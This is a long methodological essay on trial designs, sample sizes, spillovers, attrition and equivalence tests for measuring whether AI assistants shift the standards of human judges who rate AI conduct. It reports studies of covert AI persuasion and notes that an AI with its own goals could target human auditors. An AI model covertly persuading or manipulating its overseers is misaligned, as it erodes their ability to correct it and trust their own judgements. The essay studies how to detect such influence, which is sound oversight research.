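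A trial within one team can miss even more than this. Baird and colleagues give the example of deworming where worm infections are common. Treated people soon catch worms again, so they end up hardly better off than their untreated neighbours, although treating nearly everyone would work. Something similar could happen in a team that discusses every case until its members agree. The assistant might make the whole team 5 points more lenient, with no difference between the judges who use it and those who don't. Giving the assistant to everyone in some teams and no one in others would reveal the 5-point change, but not how much of it came from colleagues.

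With a third set of teams at 20%, the laboratory could see whether spillovers grow steadily with the number of exposed colleagues or appear only once those colleagues are in the majority. If the laboratory mainly wants to know how steeply the effects rise between two shares, Baird and colleagues show that the best two shares are equally far above and below 50%. These are about 15% and 85% if teammates' scores are unrelated, and further apart if teammates tend to score alike. Choosing shares this way makes the estimate of the average effect less precise.

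Spillovers are also hard to detect because few judges experience them without being exposed themselves. In the example, only 120 unexposed judges are on exposed teams. If individual drift scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the spillover estimate of 1.2 points has a standard error of 1.0, even before allowing for similarities within teams.

Researchers have used two-stage randomization to study behaviour that depends on social norms. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that randomly assigned each village a dosage (the share of households to treat) and then randomly chose the households. The researchers expected neighbours to influence each other because the programme tried to change community norms as well as individual habits.

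### Leaks between teams and contagion within them

Sometimes a laboratory has too few teams to trust the usual formulas for standard errors. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026) developed tests for this situation in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*. To test whether spillovers differ between teams at 20% and teams at 60%, the laboratory looks only at the unexposed judges in those teams. It shuffles the two labels among the teams, much as it can shuffle the dates in a staggered start, and checks whether the real labels give an unusually large gap. Rerunning the whole lottery would be a mistake because some unexposed judges would become exposed, and nobody knows how they would have scored then.

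The test needs no assumption about how scores vary, but it can't make up for having few teams. With two teams at each share, there are only six ways to assign the labels, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six.

The test also assumes that teams don't influence each other. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong point out that random assignment doesn't guarantee this. If exposed teams make untouched teams 0.5 points more lenient, the true background change in the example is 1.1 points and the total effect is 5.7. The laboratory can reduce this influence by keeping teams in separate buildings and chat channels. It can also check whether untouched teams change more when they share a floor with exposed ones, ideally after assigning the floors at random.

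A senior judge whom everyone consults may influence a team more than ten recruits do, which would violate another common assumption, that only the number of exposed colleagues matters. Choosing the exposed judges at random averages over such differences, but the average won't predict what happens if the laboratory later gives AI assistants to senior judges first.

Even the direct effect can mislead when an outcome spreads from person to person. *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (2018) shows that a treatment that makes people less likely both to catch a disease and to pass it on can still have a harmful "direct effect" in a two-stage trial. This can happen because, in a group with a fixed number of treated people, each treated person has one fewer treated companion than each untreated person does.

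Suppose judges work in pairs and one member of each pair gets the assistant. The assistant makes its user 1 point more lenient, and the user's arguments make the partner 2 points more lenient. The direct effect is then 1 − 2 = −1, as if the assistant made judges stricter, although it made both more lenient. The error is much smaller in the teams of 20, where an exposed judge has 15 exposed colleagues and an unexposed judge has 16. If each exposed colleague adds 0.075 points, the direct effect of 4.0 is only 0.075 points too low.

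### ChatGPT's words in human speech

The size of any spillovers between judges is unknown. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) notes that most research has covered the immediate effects of talking to an AI, and that much less is known about whether those effects carry over into later conversations between people. The best evidence that AI's influence spreads beyond conversations with it concerns vocabulary.

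Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, counted how often podcasts used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They identified these words by having AI models edit human texts and checking which words became more common. The enlarged version of the study covers 824,634 episodes that a classifier had rated as spontaneous conversation, so the speakers were probably not reading out AI-written text.

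The researchers could not observe people in a world without ChatGPT, so they compared words instead. For each word, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mix matched the word's frequency over time before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than its control 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates before the real one, they found no such rise.

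Spillovers can bias this comparison too. If ChatGPT also changed how often people use the control words, the controls no longer show what would have happened without it. Yakura and colleagues left close synonyms out of the controls for this reason, but they acknowledge they can't rule out the problem.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two words, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

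The experiment shows that a chatbot can change its users' speech, at least for a few minutes. The podcasts suggest that the change lasts and that other people hear it. But nobody recorded which podcast speakers used ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show that its words reached people who don't use it. To show how they could, Yakura and colleagues rely on a simulation in which a speaker with very many connections keeps using a particular word. The word spreads to people who have no direct contact with that speaker, because they copy others who do. Such spread is plausible, but in the simulation it follows from the assumption that people copy their neighbours.

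Other researchers have found a similar but weaker pattern. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of AI, such as "significant", had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences, though speakers may have written those talks with AI. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words from 17 mostly unscripted podcasts before and after 2022. Words associated with AI became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms did not.

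The results for single words were mixed. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about 31 uses to 50, which was not statistically significant, and "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. One podcast, Lex Fridman's, supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so some of the overall change may come from its guests and topics. Anderson and colleagues also caution that many of these words were already growing more common before ChatGPT, and that without a counterfactual they cannot say what caused the later rise. The larger study's tests with false release dates partly address this concern, because a steady earlier trend should have appeared in those tests too.

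The rise of "delve" didn't last. In the most recent months, its use was 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample covering all categories. By then, the press and social media had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. A researcher who looked only at those months might conclude that ChatGPT had discouraged people from saying it. A similar backlash could affect moral standards if people came to recognize certain attitudes as an AI's.

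Anderson and colleagues worry that moral and political beliefs could "seep in" the way words do. Beliefs may spread less easily than words, because a judge may have reasons not to excuse a deleted file, while saying "delve" is easy and doesn't contradict anything a speaker believes. But people are more likely to discuss their moral views with each other than their choice of verbs, which could help beliefs spread.

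### From one person to the next

A laboratory experiment gives clearer evidence that something learned from a machine can persist after contact with it ends. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 populations of people and machines with 15 of people only, each made up of successive generations. In 9 of the mixed populations, people in the last generation still used a high-scoring strategy that machines had discovered. Only one of the populations without machines found it. Because the strategy earned more points, people had good reason to copy it, but judges of AI conduct have no such score by which to compare standards.

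AI can also change what people tell each other by rewriting their messages. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models this with a network in which each person has an original opinion and repeatedly averages it with the opinions their neighbours seem to hold. Because AI edits the messages, these apparent opinions can differ from the neighbours' real ones.

Suppose all the judges in a team would initially score a case 52 for leniency. Each puts half the weight on this original opinion and half on colleagues' messages, and an AI writing tool makes every message sound 2 points more lenient. After the first round, the judges' opinions rise by 1 point. The tool then adds its 2 points to messages that are already more lenient, so the total rise becomes 1.5 points after the second round and 1.75 after the third. It settles at 2 points, even for a judge who has never used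 the tool. If the tool rewrote only half of each judge's incoming messages, the rise would settle at 1 point. The model assumes that no judge notices the change in tone and discounts it.

### Looking for spillovers in AI trials

The simplest way to look for spillovers is to ask people where they heard about a tool. Gallegos did this in the Chilean trial of a study assistant. Of the students who had not received the encouragement messages, 8% had heard about the assistant from other students and 52% had found it on the course website. In the second round, 17% of the control group had received the advice on using the assistant from other students. Another 18% said they had received the advice emails directly. They were not supposed to get these emails, so some may have misremembered or seen forwarded copies. Gallegos therefore presents his estimates as effects in a class where information spreads,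 not as the effects of reaching a single student in isolation.

Such questions trace the spread of information better than the spread of values. A student can usually remember who mentioned a new tool, but a judge may not remember which colleague first made a deleted file seem unimportant, or even know that the view came from someone else. In the picture game, 97% of participants did not report the chatbot's vocabulary pattern, which suggests that judges' answers could be unreliable too. The laboratory can still ask judges whom they talk to about cases and whether those colleagues use AI, but it should rely on the random assignment of team shares to estimate the spillover.

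The Copilot trial did not have that assignment. Dillon et al. compared workers with more and fewer close colleagues who had the assistant. Access cut weekly email time by 1.43 hours in the first group and 1.16 hours in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Workers in the study were randomly chosen to receive Copilot, but companies had also given out other licences as they chose, so teams with many licences could have differed from other teams in ways that affected the results. Even in the half of the sample with more licences, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average, so the researchers warn that they may have been unable to detect effects that appear only when most of a team has access.

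In studies without randomization, researchers sometimes drop the people most likely to have been affected by spillovers. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) estimates how writing with AI affects researchers' output. The estimated gain for 2025 was 81% when the analysis excluded comparison authors who were connected to future AI users before those users adopted AI, and 88% when it excluded those connected at any time. The estimate could have risen because AI users also made their collaborators more productive, or because the output of authors without such connections was growing more slowly anyway. The paper acknowledges that this check does not set an upper bound on the size of the spillover.

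### A society without a control group

Two-stage randomization can estimate influence that passes between teammates, but not influence that reaches every team. Let O be the combined effect of a judge's own assistant and exposed teammates, S the effect of AI on the wider society, and R all other background change. An exposed judge drifts by O + S + R, and a judge in an untouched team drifts by S + R. The difference between them is O, because S cancels along with R, however many teams there are and however the laboratory assigns them.

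In the example, scores in teams that did not use AI changed by 1.6 points. New guidelines may have caused 0.6 points of this change, and news, films and conversations that AI had influenced may have caused the other 1.0. The split could equally be the reverse, with the same scores. The laboratory should therefore describe the 1.6 points as change without AI use in the judge's own team, not as change without AI.

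Giving the assistant to every team wouldn't solve this. It would expose every judge in the laboratory, but schools, newspapers and laws would stay the same. Those institutions may also change when most people in a country use AI.

Researchers have to compare larger units to capture wider influence. Suppose the laboratory has offices in six cities and randomly gives the assistant to three of them. The comparison includes everything that spreads within an office, even between teams. But there are only 20 ways to choose three offices out of six, so even if the assistant had no effect, the largest possible difference in a given direction would occur 5% of the time. A local event, such as a scandal about AI in one city, could also easily be mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

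An AI company could introduce a new service in randomly chosen regions a year before the others. Residents of every region, including people who never use AI, would score the same anchor cases. A difference between non-users in early and late regions could be a spillover through local workplaces, schools and media, but it could also arise because the service changes who remains a non-user. The study should therefore also compare all residents of the early and late regions, users and non-users together. Neither comparison would detect influence that spreads through national news or the internet.

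Countries are more separate, especially if they have different languages and media, but there are few of them and nobody is likely to assign AI to them at random. Countries that restrict AI or adopt it late may also differ in wealth, politics and trust in technology. Researchers could build a synthetic control for such a country from a weighted mix of others, much as Yakura and colleagues did for words, and see whether the two diverge when access to AI changes. A sudden effect would be easier to recognize than a gradual one, since other slow changes could also make the countries diverge.

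Even then, people in the country with less AI would watch foreign films, buy foreign software and read translated articles, some of them made with AI. The comparison would estimate the effect of having more AI rather than less, and any influence that had already reached both countries equally would cancel out again.

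## How many judges, and for how long

All the trials described so far need enough judges to tell an effect of AI from chance. For two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number:

judges per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups' means, in standard deviations of the outcome. The 1.96 is the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is d. For 90% power, the 15.7 becomes 21.0.

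The laboratory's drift scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2 points (d = 0.2), the trial needs about 390 judges per group, and an effect half that size requires four times as many. With 600 judges per group, the smallest effect the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is 1.6 points.

Encouragement trials need many more people, because the groups differ less when encouragement raises AI use only slightly. If using AI adds 0.2 standard deviations and encouragement raises use by 50 percentage points, the groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations, and the laboratory needs about 1,570 judges per group. If encouragement raises use by 11 percentage points, as in the Chilean trial of a study assistant, the laboratory needs about 32,400 per group.

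### What baseline scores save

Using drift scores, which subtract each judge's baseline, already reduces the number of judges needed to 390 per group. Comparing end-of-year scores alone would take about 660 per group, because those scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, which makes a 2-point difference only 0.15 standard deviations.

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the factors by which a baseline changes this number. If r is the correlation between baseline and end scores, comparing changes multiplies it by 2 − 2r. A regression that predicts end scores from baseline scores and group multiplies it by 1 − r², which is never worse. The laboratory scores its anchor cases twice before the trial, and if all three measurements are equally correlated, adjusting for the average of the two baselines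 gives a factor of 1 − 2r²/(1 + r). For an effect of 2 points, the numbers per group are roughly:

| Analysis | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| End scores only | 660 | 660 |
| Drift scores | 660 | 400 |
| End scores adjusted for one baseline | 500 | 340 |
| End scores adjusted for two baselines | 440 | 280 |

(The 400 differs from the earlier 390 only through rounding.)

The laboratory has to guess the correlation in advance, and if it guesses too high, it will recruit too few judges. If it assumes 0.7, recruits 340 judges per group and then finds a correlation of 0.5, the study's power with one baseline will be about 64% instead of 80%. Walters and colleagues collected 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials in which patients rated their own health. The average was 0.50, half were between 0.41 and 0.60, and they tended to be lower when the measurements were further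 apart. Judges' standards may be steadier than patients' health, but the correlation between two baselines a few weeks apart will probably still be higher than the correlation over a year.

A pilot can also give a wrong estimate of the spread of scores. Walters and colleagues describe a trial of shoulder exercises whose investigators first planned for 91 patients per group, assuming a standard deviation of 24 points. A pilot with 24 patients then suggested a standard deviation of about 17, and with that figure and a correlation of 0.5, the investigators cut the number to 34 per group. Most of the cut came from the smaller standard deviation, but a pilot of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 13 to 24.

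### What randomizing whole teams costs

To limit spillovers, the laboratory may give the assistant to whole teams. But teammates tend to score alike, so each additional judge from the same team provides less new information. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the usual correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

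Here m is the number of judges per team, and the ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams rather than within them. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a guide for medical educators, gives a typical ICC range of 0.01 to 0.10 for programmes at teaching sites. With teams of 20 and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and detecting 2 points of drift takes about 765 judges, or 39 teams, per group. The laboratory has only 30 teams per group, which is enough to detect a drift of about 2.3 points.

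Adding teams helps much more than enlarging them. At an ICC of 0.05, 30 teams of 20 provide as much information as about 308 unrelated judges. Doubling the size of each team raises that to 407, while doubling the number of teams raises it to 615. If teams differ in size, using the average size in the formula makes the trial too small.

For drift scores, the ICC depends on whether teammates change together. A team that has always been strict doesn't raise it, because adjusting for the baseline removes that strictness, but a team whose leader spends the year arguing for leniency does. Rutterford and colleagues note that this adjustment is arguably the most effective way to lower the ICC, and that researchers often publish ICCs without saying whether they made it. Choosing a high ICC to be safe can make a trial needlessly large.

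### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The size of the effect is the hardest number to supply. Teng and colleagues found large shifts in moral ratings after five minutes with a chatbot, but their chatbot raised the subject and argued for a particular side. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that waited for the subject to come up.

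According to the abstract, the experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

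Under the formula above, a trial without baseline adjustment needs about 120 people per group to detect an effect of 0.36 and about 13,600 to detect one of 0.034. If a laboratory plans for the larger effect and the true effect is the smaller one, its trial will probably miss it. In the opposite case, the laboratory will pay for far more people than it needs.

The average effect may be small because covert argument hardly works or because the policy seldom came up. If only one person in ten discussed the policy with the chatbot, and the others were unaffected, the effect on those who did would be 0.34, about as large as that of the open conversation. Which explanation is right matters for judges of AI conduct, because their work raises the relevant topic all day.

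The two effects may also differ less in the long run. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so the 0.36 was probably measured soon after that conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, about a seventh of the initial effect remained after 5 to 10 months. If the 0.36 faded as much, about 0.05 would be left.

### Whether judges resemble users or volunteers

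The same paper provides the best evidence for expecting large effects. AI models discussed ten British policy questions with volunteers and moved their attitudes further than any group of human persuaders did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters they had coached.

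*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports similar results from surveys with 19,145 people. One experiment measured support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition. A conversation with an AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short video of a human advocate. The AI's effect is close to the 21 points from the open conversation in Kalla's field experiment, so such conversations seem clearly persuasive, but the field experiment casts doubt on how often they happen.

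In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that studies make persuasion unusually easy, because participants volunteer their attention, trust the AI by default and may not hold their views strongly. When one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections sent voters messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% replied. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also considers it harder to get people's attention than to persuade them once they are listening.

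This obstacle largely disappears for overseers, because the laboratory pays them to read AI output closely, and they read a great deal of it. In the contest with debaters, how far a persuader moved people depended strongly on how many factual claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. People could hardly tell whether the claims were true. The researchers mention human auditors as possible targets of an AI with its own goals.

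An assistant can also change people's beliefs without trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI. An AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one instructed to persuade. An assistant that explains why each deletion was reasonable could influence judges in the same way. However, a conspiracy theory is a belief about facts, and a person may correct such a belief without changing any of their standards.

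On the other hand, Kalla's chatbot was instructed to change people's standards and still had little effect, while a judge's assistant normally has no such instructions. An assistant that defends some actions and criticizes others may also push judges in both directions, so the average barely moves. Judges work from guidelines, and the laboratory can give them logs to check an AI's claims against. They also have reason to be suspicious of what they read.

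It isn't clear how much suspicion protects people from persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, a chatbot persuaded people less when they had been told that it was meant to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, a similar warning made no detectable difference. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by an estimated 1.8 points less with the warning, but the plausible range was from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more, so the warning may have removed about half of the effect or none of it.

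The assigned conversations are therefore the better guide to attention in an overseer's work, but the field experiment is the better guide to the size of a lasting change, because it measured the cumulative effect of weeks of ordinary use. The laboratory should expect an effect well below 0.36 and take seriously the possibility that it is as small as 0.034. With two baselines and a correlation of 0.7, the laboratory can detect a shift of about 1.4 points, or 0.1 standard deviations of the end scores, with its 1,200 judges. Detecting an effect of 0.034 would require about 5,800 judges per group, so roughly ten laboratories of its size would have to run the same trial and combine their data.

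### Small drifts over a longer time

A longer trial can substitute for a larger one if the influence accumulates. If the effect in Kalla's experiment kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 0.034 × 52/8 = 0.22 standard deviations after a year, and a trial would need only about 320 people per group to detect it. If the effect had already levelled off at eight weeks, a year-long trial would need as many people as an eight-week one.

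Which of these happens depends on how quickly each week's influence fades. Suppose the assistant adds 0.1 points of leniency a week:

| Share of earlier influence that fades each week | After 8 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 points | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 1.0 point |

No realistic trial could tell the two rows apart after eight weeks, but a trial with the laboratory's 1,200 judges could easily do so after a year. An eight-week trial that finds almost no effect is therefore good evidence against a fast effect, but weak evidence about effects over a judge's career.

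Nobody yet knows which row is closer to the truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists as an open problem whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects of the first.

The laboratory should run the trial for as long as the exposure it wants to study, which for permanent staff is at least a year. It can measure the judges' values at 3, 6 and 12 months to see how they change over time, but it should choose one of these measurements in advance as the main result. The drawbacks of a longer trial are that baseline scores predict later ones less well and more judges resign.

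### Judges who leave

If the laboratory expects 20% of judges to leave, it can recruit 490 per group instead of 390. This restores the trial's precision, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if the assistant affects who leaves.

Suppose 600 judges get the assistant, and 150 of them were strict at baseline. Strict judges drift by 2 points on average and the others by 6, so the true mean drift is 5.0. By the end of the year, half of the strict judges and a tenth of the others have resigned. The 75 strict judges and 405 others who remain have a mean drift of 5.4.

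Weighting can correct this. The laboratory estimates each judge's chance of staying from what it recorded at the start, then weights each remaining judge by the inverse of that chance. A strict judge, with a 50% chance of staying, counts twice, and any other judge, with a 90% chance, counts 1.11 times. The weighted mean is 5.0 again. But this works only if the strict judges who left would have drifted as much as the strict judges who stayed. A judge who resigns because they can't tolerate the assistant's leniency would probably have drifted less.

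Bounds need no such assumption about who left. The usual method, Lee bounds, comes from the economist David Lee. Suppose 90% of the judges without the assistant stay, compared with 80% of those with it, and the mean drift scores of those who remain are 3.0 and 5.4. If the assistant drives some judges away and keeps none who would otherwise have left, then 60 of the 540 judges who remain in the group without the assistant would have resigned if they had received it. Because nobody knows which 60, the laboratory first removes the 60 with the highest drift scores, then puts them back and removes the 60 with the lowest.

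If drift scores follow a bell curve, each removal moves the mean by about 2.1 points. The effect of the assistant on judges who would stay whichever group they were in is then between 0.2 and 4.5 points, before allowing for chance error. That range is almost too wide to be useful. If 88% of the judges with the assistant had stayed instead of 80%, the bounds would have been about 0.5 points either side of the estimate. The laboratory may therefore gain more by paying judges to complete the last measurement, even after they resign, than by hiring more judges.

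The contest between AI and human persuaders used both remedies. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of the participants in each study left before giving their final answer, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between conditions. Lee bounds on the AI's lead over humans stayed above zero. About 69% of participants in the attitude studies returned for the follow-up months later. Return rates were similar for people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained under both weighting and bounds. Retention differed much more between groups in the trial that paid people to give up ChatGPT, and the same could easily happen with judges who dislike their assistant.

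### The smallest drift that matters

A trial can find no significant effect because there is no meaningful difference, or because the study is too small or its data too variable to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). To tell these apart, the laboratory has to specify how large a drift would matter and then test whether the data rule it out.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. If the smallest drift that matters is 2 points, the laboratory tests whether the effect is below 2 and whether it is above −2, each at the 5% level. If both results are significant, the laboratory can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2.

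The ordinary test and the equivalence test answer different questions, so there are four possible results:

| Judges per group | Estimated effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5 | −0.6 to 1.6 | −0.4 to 1.4 | No effect detected, and a drift of 2 points ruled out |
| 100 | 0.5 | −2.3 to 3.3 | −1.8 to 2.8 | Inconclusive |
| 600 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 2.3 | Real effect, possibly large enough to matter |
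| 13,600 | 0.34 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Real effect, but too small to matter |

The first two trials have the same estimate, and neither is significant, but only the first should reassure the laboratory. The same reasoning applies to Kalla's estimate of 0.034. If the three groups were equally large, its 90% interval without baseline adjustment would run from about −0.04 to 0.11, which would rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations but not one of 0.1.

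If AI has no effect, an equivalence test has 80% power when the number of judges per group is about 17.1 divided by the square of the smallest effect that matters, again in standard deviations. With 600 judges per group, the laboratory has a 93% chance of ruling out a drift of 2 points, but only a 7% chance of ruling out 1 point. Raising the latter to 80% would take about 1,700 judges per group.

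Choosing the limit requires a judgement about consequences. Suppose the laboratory accepts an AI's action if it scores at least 50, and 1.5% of cases fall in each one-point band just below that. If scores drifted up by 2 points, the laboratory would accept another 3% of all cases. It might tolerate this for harmless mistakes but not for deleted files, in which case it needs a separate limit for each.

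A good argument for a strict limit on drift is that judges' individual errors tend to average out over many verdicts, but a shift they share doesn't, and a system trained on those verdicts could learn it. The argument for a looser limit is that the laboratory already tolerates changes in scores when it revises its guidelines, and these may be several points. Setting the limit far below such ordinary changes would require thousands of judges. But the laboratory chooses its revisions and can reverse them, while it may not notice a drift at all.

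Researchers often have no such basis for a limit. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, found no comparable earlier evidence to base one on, so it used a conventional 0.10 standard deviations. For the laboratory, that limit would be 1 point of drift, which its trial is too small to rule out.

Lakens recommends fixing the limits before the study. A laboratory that sets them after seeing an interval from −1.8 to 2.8 could declare that only a drift of 3 points matters, and report an inconclusive trial as evidence that no meaningful drift occurred.

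## Telling AI influence from its rival explanations

Even in a large, well-run trial, something other than the assistant's opinions can cause a difference between groups. For example, judges may have been pleased to be invited, or the assistant may have led some of them to drop out. The table shows the pattern of drift to expect under each explanation when the laboratory randomly assigns doses, invitations, start dates or breaks from AI.

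| Explanation | Doses | Encouragement | Staggered starts | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI influence | Drift varies with the assigned dose | Groups differ, most where the invitation raises AI use most | Each group departs from the waiting judges after it starts | Groups differ, unless the influence is permanent and complete |
| Background change | All arms drift alike | Both groups drift alike | All groups move in the same month | All groups drift alike |
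| Selection | Drift follows the dose judges choose to use, not the assigned dose | Users differ from non-users, but the assigned groups don't differ | No pattern, unless judges influence their own dates | Judges who break the rules differ from those who comply |
| Practice | Drift varies with the dose if help changes how judges spend their time | Groups differ if AI use does the same | Groups depart after starting, for the same reason | Groups differ as abstaining judges regain practice |
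| Reaction to being encouraged (or told to stop) | Assisted arms all differ from the unassisted arm by the same amount | Invited judges differ even if they can't use AI | Scores jump when judges learn their date, then stay level | Scores jump when judges learn of the break |
| Dropout | Arms differ if the dose affects who leaves | Groups differ if the invitation affects who leaves | Groups depart as judges leave after starting | Groups differ if the break affects who leaves |
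| Spillover | Arms become more alike | Groups become more alike | Waiting judges drift more as colleagues start | Groups become more alike |

Practice is hard to distinguish from AI influence because it can produce the same pattern in every column. Judges with an assistant may finish more cases, or judge fewer of them alone, and either could change their scores. Holding the number of cases constant removes part of the problem, and using the versions of the anchor cases that state the facts helps with the rest.

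A reaction to being encouraged can look like an AI effect that reaches its full size at a low dose. To tell the two apart, the laboratory could add an arm whose assistant formats transcripts but gives no opinions. If the judges in that arm drift as much as those in the other assisted arms, the assistant's opinions are probably not the cause.

Dropout can also look like AI influence in any of these designs. The groups started out alike, so a difference between groups in the baseline scores of the judges who remain is a warning sign.

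If all the groups drift alike, AI may have had no effect. Its influence may also have spread to every group or, in a withdrawal trial, may be permanent. The laboratory needs the untouched teams or new recruits described earlier to distinguish these possibilities.

### Whether judges move towards the AI's verdicts

A general rise in leniency has many possible causes, but few of them would move judges towards the verdicts of one particular assistant. The laboratory can test for this by having the assistant score the anchor cases before the trial. It then fits a line to the judges' changes on individual cases:

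change = c + λ × (AI's verdict − judge's baseline score) + e

Here c is the change on cases where the judge and the AI already agreed, λ is the share of the gap the judge has closed, and e is the remainder.

Suppose judges start with an average score of 50 on both cases about deleted files and cases about flattery, while the assistant gives deletions 70 and flattery 30. After a year, the scores of judges without the assistant have risen by 3 points on both. The scores of judges with it have risen by 5 points on deletions and 1 on flattery. Both groups have a mean drift score of 3, so the usual comparison shows no effect. But λ is 0.1 for the exposed judges and zero for the others, so apart from the 3-point rise both groups share, the exposed judges have moved a tenth of the way towards the assistant.

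Regression to the mean can make judges appear to move towards the AI when their values haven't changed, so the laboratory should again use one baseline measurement to calculate the gap between judge and AI, and the other to calculate the change in the judge's values. It should also compare λ between exposed and unexposed judges.

The AI's verdict may also depend on who asks. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users told AI systems their political identity, then asked identical questions. Some systems gave different answers to different identities, and Claude refused most users on contested topics but engaged more with conservatives. An assistant that remembers its judge might likewise give a strict judge stricter verdicts. The laboratory should therefore compare the verdicts in its logs with those the assistant gave before the trial.

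Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that people's text labels moved strongly towards an AI's when they saw its suggestions. They asked 410 online workers to mark the themes in quotes from community conversations, such as mistrust of vaccines. For each quote, they counted a label if at least three of five workers chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them.

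This could mislead a developer who uses such labels to evaluate an AI. GPT-4's average F1 score, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, although the model had not improved. However, the suggestions were on the screen while people worked, so the experiment does not show whether their standards would have stayed closer to GPT-4's once the suggestions were gone. Vicente and Matute's experiment, in which people kept making a biased AI's errors after its help stopped, is closer to what the laboratory needs to test.

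In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% where it agreed. People therefore rarely changed their answers unprompted, so the AI's answer must explain nearly all of the changes.

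Over a year, it is less obvious why judges move towards an assistant's verdicts. If the assistant applies the laboratory's guidelines well, judges who learn the guidelines through extra practice will also move towards its verdicts. A judge influenced by a chatbot at home could also appear to be moving towards the laboratory's assistant, because different AIs may resemble each other. Schroeder and colleagues found that the models GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with unassisted workers (0.47 and 0.44).

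### Assistants that lean opposite ways

The laboratory can strengthen the test by randomly giving half of the judges an assistant that leans towards leniency and the other half one that leans towards strictness. If background change moves all the judges 3 points towards leniency and each assistant moves its users 2 points in its own direction, the lenient assistant's users will drift by 5 points and the strict assistant's by 1. News coverage, new guidelines, practice with the anchor cases and any general reaction to having an assistant affect both groups alike, so they can't make the groups diverge.

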